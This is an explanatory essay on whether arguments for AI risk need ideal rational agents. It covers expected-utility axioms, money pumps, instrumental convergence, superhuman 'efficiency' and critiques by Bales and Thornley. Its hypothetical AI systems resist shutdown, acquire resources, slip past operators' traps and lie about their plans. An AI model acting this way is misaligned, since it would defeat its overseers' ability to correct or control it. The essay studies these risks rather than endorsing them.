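# Relative superiority over humans and idealized optimality in arguments for AI risk

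## What are ideal-agent arguments about AI, and what is the objection to them?

An ideal-agent argument about artificial intelligence predicts how advanced AI systems will behave by assuming, or trying to show, that they will be close to perfectly rational. An ideal agent has fully consistent beliefs and preferences and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Since the 2000s, writers on AI risk have used this idea to argue that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. Critics object that no real system is or could be an ideal agent. Defenders reply that the danger doesn't depend on perfection, because a system decisively better than humans at the abilities that confer power would be dangerous even if it made mistakes.

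### Expected utility and the four axioms

Suppose a raffle ticket costs $3 and gives a one-in-four chance of $20. The buyer ends up $17 ahead with probability 1/4 and $3 behind with probability 3/4, so on average she gains 1/4 × 17 − 3/4 × 3 = $2. If average money were all she cared about, she would buy. But suppose the $3 is her bus fare home. She might put the value of losing it at −10, the value of winning at +20 and the value of keeping her fare at 0. The sum for the ticket is then 1/4 × 20 − 3/4 × 10 = −2.5, and she keeps her money. Numbers of this kind, which measure how much someone wants an outcome and not how many dollars it contains, are utilities. The probability-weighted sum is the expected utility of an action. For an action *a*,

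EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where *s* runs over the ways the world might be, P(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to each, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that world.

Why should anyone choose this way? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences between gambles and laid down conditions on those preferences. The usual modern list has four axioms:

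- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. It prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then a gamble that almost surely yields A, with a small enough risk of C, is better than B for certain, and a gamble that almost surely yields C is worse.
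- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers "a 30% chance of A, otherwise C" to "a 30% chance of B, otherwise C", whatever C is, and likewise for any other probability above zero.

A representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility for some utility function. People in this debate call such an agent coherent. The agent need not store a utility function or calculate with one. The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and it doesn't establish which agents do or how an agent that nearly satisfies them will behave.

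### The money pump

To argue that a capable agent would meet the axioms, writers usually point to what it loses by breaking them. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It will pay $50 for a taxi to a city it prefers to the one it is in. If it starts in Berkeley with $150, it will ride to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, where it will have no money left.

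The example is a variant of one that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). His version uses Memphis, New York and Chicago, and it needs no swindler, because an agent with circular preferences will drive round the loop and waste its own time and energy.

The story assumes that the agent's preference for money stays steady while its preferences among cities are circular, as Arbital points out. It also assumes that the rides themselves are worth nothing to the agent, since a tourist who enjoys the drive could buy three rides and lose nothing in her own view. The taxi loop also works only against agents that violate transitivity. Philosophers have built similar money pumps for violations of completeness and independence, but for continuity they have shown only that some agents that violate it will pay a fixed sum to avoid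 a risk however small, which looks odd but is not a sure loss.

### From goals to instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His stock example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a robot that chooses actions by their effect on games won will favour actions that keep it plugged in. Computing power and money help it win too, so it will also favour actions that get them, and its goal gives no weight to anyone those actions hurt.

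That inference requires a goal about the future, a rough model of what unplugging does, and a tendency to choose actions by their consequences, but it does not require perfect rationality.

In the talk, Omohundro observed that markets and natural selection put pressure only on irrationalities that a competitor is currently exploiting. He thought a system able to redesign itself would look at every possible vulnerability and remove it, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The limit of this process is the ideal rational agent of economics. He then derived further drives, such as protecting the utility function from change, from "the assumption that all AIs want to be rational", without repeating the qualification about expense. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) first derived the drives from a rational system's maximizing expected utility, then predicted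 that a powerful enough system would end up nearly as rational as its resources allow. He thus used the ideal agent both as a premise for deriving the drives and as a prediction about powerful systems.

The forecast is the weaker of the two. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that although the expected utility theorem shows that other ways of making decisions are exploitable, this does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. The objection seems right, because a system can detect an exploitable flaw in its preferences and leave it there if fixing it would take more resources than the system is ever likely to lose through it.

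The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis is that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five such means.

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal.
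- Goal-content integrity, because an agent whose goal has changed will stop working for the present one.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection, because better technology gets more out of the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which comes in degrees. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons it has. He wrote that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. He also discussed the probabilistic counterpart of the money pump, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone with inconsistent probabilities, and concluded that it gives no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An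 agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that doesn't bet, loses little by being inconsistent. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps the convergence thesis and defines superintelligence by comparison with human performance across nearly all domains, not by optimality.

Some of Bostrom's stronger conclusions do depend on the agent being ideal. One footnote considers a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected utility maximizer could keep counting them and gathering resources for more checks, so long as no other action had higher expected utility. This argument works only if the system keeps pursuing ever smaller gains in the probability that it has met its goal, because a planner that treats 99.99% as good enough would stop there.

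### The objection

To apply the formula above exactly, an agent must weigh every relevant state of the world for every action open to it. A world described by *n* yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states. Twenty facts give about a million, and three hundred give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable because the computation needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic increase in computing power would be enough. An agent can describe the world more coarsely to make the calculation feasible, but then it misses distinctions that may matter. The same difficulty applies to a system that only behaves "as if" it were doing the calculation. If its behaviour always matched the exact maximum, it would have solved the intractable problem, whatever method it used.

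Proponents concede this. Arbital grants that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any agent with limited computing power. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. A reasoner asked how probable A is may answer 30%. If it is then asked how probable it is that A and B are both true, the mention of B may suggest a proof of A, so that it answers 40%. These answers are inconsistent, since A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. But the reasoner did nothing foolish, because its answer rose when it thought of a useful step in the proof.

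Critics add that the capable agents we can observe violate the axioms of expected utility theory. The best-known human case is the Allais paradox. In Arbital's simplified version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No single utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first choice requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m), while the second requires 0.09 × U($5m) > 0.10 × U($1m), which is the reverse inequality divided by ten. Arbital describes a money pump that takes two cents from anyone who chooses this way.

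Firms can have inconsistent preferences too. If one director ranks three factory sites X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X by majority vote. This is the same loop as in the taxi example, yet companies that decide by majority vote still prosper. Existing AI systems are also inconsistent. For example, a language model can change its choice between two options when a user merely swaps their order.

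How much the objection weakens an argument depends on the argument's conclusion. It barely affects the argument that the chess robot has a reason to stay plugged in, since that inference never used the axioms. It seriously weakens the argument for the endless recounting of paperclips. It plainly defeats the inference from "this system is very capable" to "this system is an expected utility maximizer", and from there to whatever one can prove about maximizers.

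### The reply

Humans are not ideal agents either. They make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, misjudge probabilities and run committees that revisit the same questions without settling them, yet they decide whether gorillas survive. According to this reply, the difference in ability between the two parties matters, rather than how close the stronger one comes to perfection.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. It refutes the claim that only an ideal agent could be dangerous, because one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker support for the claim that greater intelligence brings control. Carlsmith (2021), who takes the risk seriously, discusses the argument's weak points in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, using chimpanzees as the example. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have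 never controlled what happens to mice as a species. Human control over other species has limits, and culture and accumulated technology may explain it better than intelligence does; a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith thinks the most important difference between the two cases is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI.

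The defenders' reply contains three separate claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The claim that weaker premises suffice means that the worrying conclusions still follow logically when the ideal agent is replaced with something humans already resemble. Carlsmith attempts such an argument. He avoids models of utility maximization and requires only systems that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, or do something "close enough" to that for the description to predict their behaviour. His standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco. Theorems about power-seeking in suboptimal agents bear directly on whether weaker premises suffice.

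The argument assumes that AI systems will have human-like planning and a fair degree of consistency. Its defenders expect selection to produce these traits through training, competition, and developers who keep the systems that work. Arbital gives the example of an AI that spends money on circular taxi rides. Its programmers would rather it didn't, and the AI may notice the waste as well. Strong enough selection should remove at least the failures that humans could predict in advance, which is a weaker requirement than coherence. Arbital also acknowledges that some form of training might produce a highly capable agent while overlooking a particular inconsistency.

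The gorilla comparison gives hardly any support to the empirical claim that the needed level is within reach. The gap between humans and gorillas is enormous, and nobody knows how much smaller a gap would be enough. The choice of human standard also matters. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology, not unaided individuals. An AI system could outperform every individual expert in its field and still face governments and companies that pool the work of many thousands of people and run their own AI systems.

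## What does it mean to be better than humans without being optimal?

"Better than humans" could describe a program that narrowly beats a champion or one that wins after giving the champion a large head start. Anyone who replaces the ideal agent in an argument with a merely superior one has to specify how superior it is, because each level of superiority supports different predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who wrote most of Arbital's pages on the subject, has made the most detailed attempt to separate the levels.

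### A scale of relative ability

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* grades a machine's ability in one domain at a time, usually compared with the people who build or operate it.

| Level | Example | What people should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman: can do nothing its operators can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master | None of its tactics will surprise them |
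| Infrahuman: weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master | A tactic may surprise them, but the overall standard of play won't |
| Par-human: wins some, loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | They can't rely on winning a contest against it |
| High-human: as good as exceptional humans | Chess programs just before 1996 | It will probably see the strategies that a human sees |
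| Superhuman: always wins | Chess programs in 2006 | It will use strategies they didn't think of, and may do things no human can |
| Efficient: human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs around 2016 | It will see every opportunity that a human sees |
| Strongly superhuman: far above the human level | Computer arithmetic; Go programs in 2017 | It may act faster than they can react, or win from a much worse starting position |
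| Optimal: nothing could do better | Checkers programs in 2007 | No particular margin over humans |

"Always wins" is too strict a standard for superhuman play, even in chess. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, with two wins and four draws. Arbital's *Superintelligent* has a looser grade, "weakly superhuman", for a system that is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. A system can be called superhuman if it is better than every human in a stated domain, even if it sometimes draws, loses or makes visible mistakes.

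Computers are strongly superhuman at both arithmetic and Go. Humans understand arithmetic perfectly well, but computers do it billions of times faster. In Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo also appeared to use knowledge of the game that humans lacked. Arbital quotes players who had thought they were one or two handicap stones (extra stones that the weaker player places before the game begins) short of perfect play. After playing AlphaGo, they estimated the gap at three or four stones. A domain's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and it limits how far any system can surpass humans there.

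### Why the levels don't form a ladder

The scale combines how well a program does against humans, how visible its mistakes are and how far it is from perfect, but a program can do well on one of these measures without doing well on the others. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, and two perfect players always draw, so even an optimal program is not superhuman at the game. In a more complex game, a program can be strongly superhuman and still make moves that human masters can see are wrong. People showed this when they found ways to beat Go programs far stronger than themselves.

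Some of the levels imply others. An optimal player is efficient, because nobody can suggest an improvement on perfect play. An efficient player is at least as good as the humans it is efficient relative to, because any of them with a better strategy could improve its play by telling it to copy them. But a long record of beating everyone doesn't prove that a system is efficient, because it can win despite errors that a spectator could point out.

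The level also depends on where one draws the boundary of the domain. Arbital describes a superintelligence that badly wants to win a real game of tic-tac-toe and sabotages its opponent. It cannot play the nine squares better than a human can, but it has plenty of ways to outperform humans if the domain includes the room where the two players are sitting.

### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

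Yudkowsky's arguments rely mostly on the level called efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to some people, within a domain, if it never makes a real error there that they can systematically predict.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. The agent can be wrong, even badly wrong, but the people can't predict in which direction. A superintelligence won't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. If it is epistemically efficient relative to humans, though, no human can know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. Put in symbols, if the agent estimates a quantity X at *x*, then for a person who hears the estimate,

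E(X | everything she knows, and the estimate *x*) = *x*

so her own best guess should now be *x* as well.

Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. If the agent follows strategy π\*, then

EU(π\*) ≥ EU(π) for every strategy π that the people can think of

where EU uses the agent's own preferences and π uses only options open to the agent. For an optimal agent the inequality would have to hold for every possible strategy, including those that nobody has imagined.

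The word "systematically" matters in this definition. Suppose a grandmaster disagrees with a chess engine about twenty moves and is right about one of them. If she can't tell which one, she would do worse by overruling the engine, and the engine can still count as efficient relative to her. If her one success comes from a type of position she can recognise, she can overrule the engine only in such positions, and the engine is not efficient relative to her.

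Arbital's pages disagree about whether chess engines are efficient. The page with the scale puts engines at about the efficient level in 2016, because teams of humans and computers were starting to lose to computers alone, though it notes that it lacks a citation for this. The efficiency page says engines have not reached that level, since people don't yet assume that every apparent blunder by an engine is really a clever move. Both pages could be right about different humans. An ordinary player should treat an engine as efficient because it will never make a mistake that he can recognise, but a grandmaster with hours to study the position may not need to.

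The closest thing to epistemic efficiency in ordinary life is the share price of a large company. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information. Economists dispute how far this holds, but Arbital relies only on the modest claim that nobody can reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of big American companies over a month, because traders would already have acted on any method that worked. Prices can still be badly wrong, as crashes reveal, but hardly anyone could have made a dependable living by forecasting those crashes.

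The market analogy applies only to estimates, because a market sets a price on a company but doesn't choose what the company should do. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a well-traded market and get back a thorium reactor design that is sure to match the best one any human could propose. There are no known examples of instrumental efficiency relative to all humans outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. This makes the analogy less useful for arguments about AI risk, which are mostly about which strategies a system will choose.

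Arbital's reason for expecting a very capable system to be efficient is that any line of thought by which a human could foresee the system's mistake is also open to the system, which can then correct for it. A reader's comment under the page turns this into a proof. It assumes that an AI never keeps a bias it knows about and that it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors, and concludes that no human could predict an error that the AI had missed. But the second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof needs the AI to be at least as good as humans at finding its errors in every case, and a system could be much better on average and still overlook an error that a human can see.

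Certain predictions about a system are easy to rule out if it is instrumentally efficient. For example, a paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which seems likely to produce more paperclips. Then either the AI won't follow X, or Y has a hidden flaw, or X is better than it looks. The listener can't conclude that the AI will follow Y, because there may be a third plan, better than both, that no human has thought of.

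### Predicting the result but not the moves

If a stronger system will use strategies that we haven't thought of, it may seem that we can predict nothing about it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into a version of this problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the thought to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. The programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves unaided. In principle they could have worked through the program's calculations by hand, but that would amount to running the program very slowly, and no one could finish in the time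 a game allows.

The programmers could still predict that Deep Blue would probably win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to explain how. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing from those probabilities. On each turn, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

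Suppose Deep Blue makes a move to which an observer gave a probability of 2%. It has calculated that this move is better than all the ones she thought likelier, so she should expect the game to go worse for its opponent. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has randomly drawn a move she had good reason to think was poor, so she should expect the game to go better for its opponent. The difference is that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to winning, which her list of probabilities leaves out.

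None of this requires optimal play. Chess ratings forecast results from past results alone. In the Elo system, as *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) explains, a lead of 100 rating points predicts that the stronger player will take 64% of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. The usual formula gives an expected share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

for a lead of *d* points, so a lead of 400 predicts about 91%. Someone who can barely play chess can make this forecast. It does assume that the next opponent resembles the earlier ones, and it can fail badly against an opponent who has found a specific weakness. It also tells us little about games as simple as tic-tac-toe, where the weaker party already knows the best play.

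### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If the standard is superiority over individual humans, large companies seem to have met it long ago. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) considered the risk of a robot takeover very small but argued that corporations are already artificial intelligent agents. *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation* sets out a stronger view, that corporations are misaligned superintelligences because they outperform individuals at many tasks and pursue profit instead of humanity's goals. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the label only in a limited sense. Corporations come closest to what Bostrom called collective superintelligence, but he reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

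How much a company gains from its size depends on the task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* contrasts aircraft design with Go. Boeing can divide the design of an airliner among thousands of engineers and produce something far better than any one of them could design. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would not have played much better than its best player, so it would have lost to the world champion. Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a large group who voted on each move. The article argues that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

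Corporations clearly fail the test of instrumental efficiency. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive or drops a policy that investors had considered a mistake for years. A trader who spots an underpriced share can profit by buying it, which helps correct the price, but she has no comparable way to profit from replacing a bad chief executive, so the mistake persists. Corporations mostly fail the epistemic test too, and few even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time.

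All this is a good reason not to call corporations superintelligent in Yudkowsky's sense, but it gives little reason to think that efficiency separates harmless systems from dangerous ones. Arbital lists several other differences. A corporation consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help it kill them. It faces governments and rivals of similar ability, and it can't think faster than its staff or make copies of them. An AI system might have none of these limits and still make mistakes that humans could see. Even corporations hold a great deal of power over individuals despite their well-known blunders.

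### Do the arguments need efficiency?

A commenter on the efficiency page makes a similar criticism, arguing that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. On this view, when a system goes from being smarter than humans in some ways to being smarter in every way, it becomes harder for humans to do anything useful, but the safety problem and the system's economic value don't change in kind. The commenter adds that assuming superiority in every way makes the safety problem easier, presumably because designers could then count on the system to understand whatever its users understand.

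Another comment, on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the view that researchers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and the view that most of the key difficulties arise at intermediate levels of power, where AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The archived comments are unsigned. They sound like Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky under his own name elsewhere on the site, but the attribution is a guess.

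The answer on the efficiency page, also unsigned but apparently Yudkowsky's, defends the concept on the grounds that enough raw cognitive power should produce efficiency and that the concept is a quick way to dismiss bad predictions. It then concedes that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". Finally, it argues that an AI which isn't efficient in any domain doesn't matter, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This contradicts the rest of the page, where chess programs far better than any human player still aren't efficient. The claim holds only if efficiency is measured relative to ordinary players, which makes it too weak to support much.

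The critic's argument seems stronger, and Yudkowsky's other writing supports it. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) ties resistance to an off switch to knowing what being switched off would do to the system's goals, which is also what Omohundro's chess robot needed to know. A system could know this and still be very bad at predicting elections.

Being slightly worse than the best possible rival may not reduce the chance of winning a contest by much either. In a debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano (2015) imagined two AI projects competing, with the more productive one taking over the world. If luck typically moves each project's productivity up or down by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. The handicap would matter more with more competitors, or over a longer race in which luck evened out. Christiano also warned that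 people easily mistake an approach that is 0.0001% as effective as its rival for one that is 10% as effective.

Giving up the assumption that a system is efficient weakens some arguments much more than others. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of noticing each opportunity or danger that humans can see, independently of the rest. If there are three ways for it to get more computing power, its chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.05³, or about 99.99%. If its operators have set twenty traps and it has to notice every one, its chance of doing so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Its oversights barely weaken an argument that it will find some route to more resources, but they greatly weaken an argument that humans could never catch it. Real oversights would not be independent, because one blind spot could make the system miss all three routes or several of the traps. The system would then be less certain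 to find a route and more likely to avoid every trap than these figures suggest.

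## What does the coherence argument claim when it is made relative to human opponents?

In his argument about coherence, which Arbital presents under the title *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky expects that humans won't be able to say in advance where such an agent will fail. He wrote "appear" because he doesn't expect any real agent to be fully coherent. Whether humans can predict the failures matters because a system's oversights are easier to exploit if people can predict them.

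### The argument and its two versions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility or the laws of probability will, in some situations, do something that leaves it plainly worse off, as the taxi rider does.
2. Strong and general optimization removes such behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If humans can predict a violation in advance, it is cheap to find. If it is large enough for humans to care about, it is also costly enough to be worth fixing.
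4. So humans will not be able to predict any particular large violation by a sufficiently optimized agent.

The second premise can hold even if neither the agent nor its programmers notice the waste. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, will weaken a wasteful habit if the waste lowers the reward. Particular losses only need to lead to particular corrections, so nobody needs a theory of rationality.

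The third premise makes the argument relative to humans, and its first half relies on the same reasoning as the case for efficiency. The second half is weaker, because a violation of coherence can matter a great deal to people but barely harm the agent. Suppose an AI's answers about its own plans change with the order of the questions. Its operators might use this inconsistency to catch it in a lie, but until they do, the agent loses nothing and training has nothing to correct.

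Since perfect coherence takes too much computation, Arbital suggests two ways to state the conclusion. The ambitious version is that some weaker standard of rationality suits reasoners with limited computing power, and that optimized agents will obey it strictly as far as humans can tell. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but admits that nobody knows what the standard is. It would have to include a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have been neither proved nor refuted. The modest version is the conclusion in step 4, and he recommends basing any practical argument on it.

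The earlier example of the theorem and the lemma fits the modest version. Under that version, a human may notice afterwards that the reasoner's two answers are inconsistent, but she could not have known beforehand that mentioning this lemma would make them so. If she could have, the reasoner could have thought of the lemma first.

### The loopholes

Some incoherence may not harm the agent. Neither the agent nor its makers would then use even a little computing power to remove it, and humans might be able to predict it reliably. But humans couldn't use it against the agent, because incoherence that let them push the agent into an outcome it liked less, or make it spend resources it would otherwise have kept, would be harmful.

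A system might also be powerful without being highly optimized. Arbital's example is a fixed set of known algorithms running on enormous computing power, with some barrier that stops the system from rewriting itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky gave only a 75% probability to the claim that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization.

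Even strong optimization may leave inconsistencies that show up only in unfamiliar situations, because developers can't train a system in every situation it will meet. Developers may also keep an inconsistency on purpose. If they are unsure which moral theory is right, they might have an AI pick one at random for each decision, and its choices over time would then fit no single theory. Arbital adds that any such inconsistency would have to survive both training and the agent's efforts to improve itself.

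A way of making decisions that violates the axioms may even be better, since humans haven't studied the subject long enough to rule that out. Yudkowsky therefore warns against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

### Bales on exploitation

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined a stronger argument, which concludes that advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility, and not merely look that way to humans. According to Harris's summary of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the argument needs three claims, and Bales rejects them all. Bales calls them exploitability (an agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a series of choices that ends in a sure loss), avoidance (advanced AI won't be open to such losses) and informativeness (knowing that an AI acts as if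 it maximized expected utility helps people predict what it will do).

Exploitability fails at the continuity axiom. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and that would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A⁻ be A minus one penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. Then

A⁻ ≻ B ≻ *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for every *p* between 0 and 1

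where X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, and *p* is the chance of getting A. If the agent holds the gamble, it will pay a penny to have A for certain. It will pay the same penny whether the chance of C is 10% or one in a trillion. But it gets rid of a risk in return, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022) writes that money-pump arguments can defend every axiom, and his book has a chapter on continuity. Bales, who cites the book, finds no argument for continuity that ends in a sure loss.

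An AI might have a respectable reason to violate continuity. If it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, it would accept a fixed loss to reduce the chance of that suffering by any amount, however small. A swindler who promised it infinite benefits for £100 wouldn't necessarily get the money, because the AI might expect to do more with £100 elsewhere. This gap in the argument shouldn't reassure anyone who is worried about AI, because an agent that sees infinite stakes in its work has at least as much reason to resist shutdown as an ordinary maximizer.

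The case against avoidance matters more for the relative argument, because it concerns which inconsistencies there is reason to remove during development. Some inconsistencies waste resources even without an opponent, as the taxi rider's do. Many others do no harm unless an opponent exploits them. That opponent has to know about the inconsistent preferences, want to profit from them and have the means to do so. An agent with circular preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of the mineral to trade. An available adversary is an opponent that exists and has the knowledge, computing power and access to carry out an exploit. An agent gains nothing from removing an inconsistency that no available adversary can exploit and that ordinary events won't turn into a loss.

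Even if an agent's preferences are consistent and satisfy every axiom, fraudsters can also deceive it, investors with better information can buy from it cheaply, and governments can coerce it with military threats.

Consistency has costs as well. Developers who spend effort on it could have spent the same effort on, say, the system's understanding of financial markets, which might save it more money. Exact consistency takes more computation than any real system has. Bales describes a less obvious cost to an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and breaks the circle by giving the successor a preference for A over C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A. Since the AI itself prefers C to A, it has built something that will pay to make matters worse. (This assumes that the AI cares about the outcomes themselves and not about who brings them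 about.)

Harris also mentions evidence that animals choose more consistently than humans, and companies whose board votes can produce circular preferences. Neither example proves much about AI, but finer-grained preferences are plausibly harder to keep consistent, so greater intelligence could reduce consistency as well as increase it.

In place of avoidance, Bales proposes the weaker claim that development will push AI systems towards immunity to exploitation, mainly in situations they are likely to face and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Because these systems will operate among humans, this may mean immunity to the exploits that humans can use. His objections to full immunity don't apply to this claim, because it doesn't cover hypothetical opponents.

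Bales's claim resembles Yudkowsky's modest version, but it concerns what people can profit from rather than what they can predict. People often predict mistakes that they can't profit from, as when investors see that a company has a bad chief executive. An AI that no human could exploit might therefore still make mistakes that humans can predict.

### Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid the money pump?

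Completeness is the next axiom in dispute. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Norway and one in Japan, and still has none after someone adds a $50 voucher to the Norway trip. The agent doesn't rank the two trips, even as equals, because an agent that was indifferent between them would choose Norway with the voucher.

In the money pump, this agent starts with Norway and the voucher. It may trade them for Japan, since it doesn't prefer them to Japan. It may then trade Japan for Norway without the voucher, which leaves it $50 worse off than when it started.

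Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that arguments like this show what people in AI safety think they show. They often cite theorems as showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (roughly, ones that some other available strategy beats) unless it acts as if it maximized expected utility. Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows what follows from its axioms, but the case for those axioms comes from money-pump arguments, which depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

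The doubtful assumption in the argument for completeness is that the agent ignores its own past choices. An agent that remembers them can refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has given up Norway with the voucher, it will refuse Norway without the voucher. It then loses nothing, even though it still doesn't rank Norway against Japan.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the pumps against escapes of this general kind. He grants that an agent that looks ahead can avoid the standard pump, but he constructs others that exploit it, and he argues that agents who escape by sticking to an earlier plan run into other problems. He asks whether such agents are rational, whereas predicting AI systems requires knowing what developers will build, and a memory rule that a philosopher considers irrational may still be easy to implement.

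Another critic, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked Thornley's conclusion more directly. The commenter found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without complete preferences. The request is fair, because such a system could be logically possible without developers ever building one.

Another objection is that an agent with the memory rule comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has traded Norway plus the voucher for Japan, it treats Japan as at least as good as what it gave up. In a world with many trades, such commitments might fill nearly all the gaps in its ranking. Thornley's defenders can answer that these commitments result from the order of the offers. If Japan had been offered first, the agent might have committed itself the other way, and when nobody has arranged the trades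 into a money pump, it can still choose either trip.

Another version of the argument concerns missed gains. An agent that starts with Norway without the voucher might refuse to swap it for Japan, and so miss a later chance to swap Japan for Norway with the voucher. But if the agent foresees the second offer, it can accept the first, even without a complete ranking.

None of these replies shows that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid exploitation. But the memory rule protects an agent only if it keeps its memory. Suppose an AI runs as two copies that trade from one account but share no records. An opponent could make the first swap with one copy and the second with the other, and the account would lose $50. So whether human opponents can exploit an AI with incomplete preferences depends partly on whether they can erase its memory or deal with its copies separately.

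### Does "acts as if it maximized utility" predict anything?

Bales rejects informativeness because of a problem that the AI researcher Rohin Shah had already made prominent. As Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out, anyone can invent a utility function that fits whatever an agent does:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

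Over *T* steps the agent scores *T*, and any agent that behaves differently scores less. A robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A are therefore both perfect maximizers. Even an agent that pays a penny for each swap from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple can be a perfect maximizer, if it values each fruit most at the moment it gets it.

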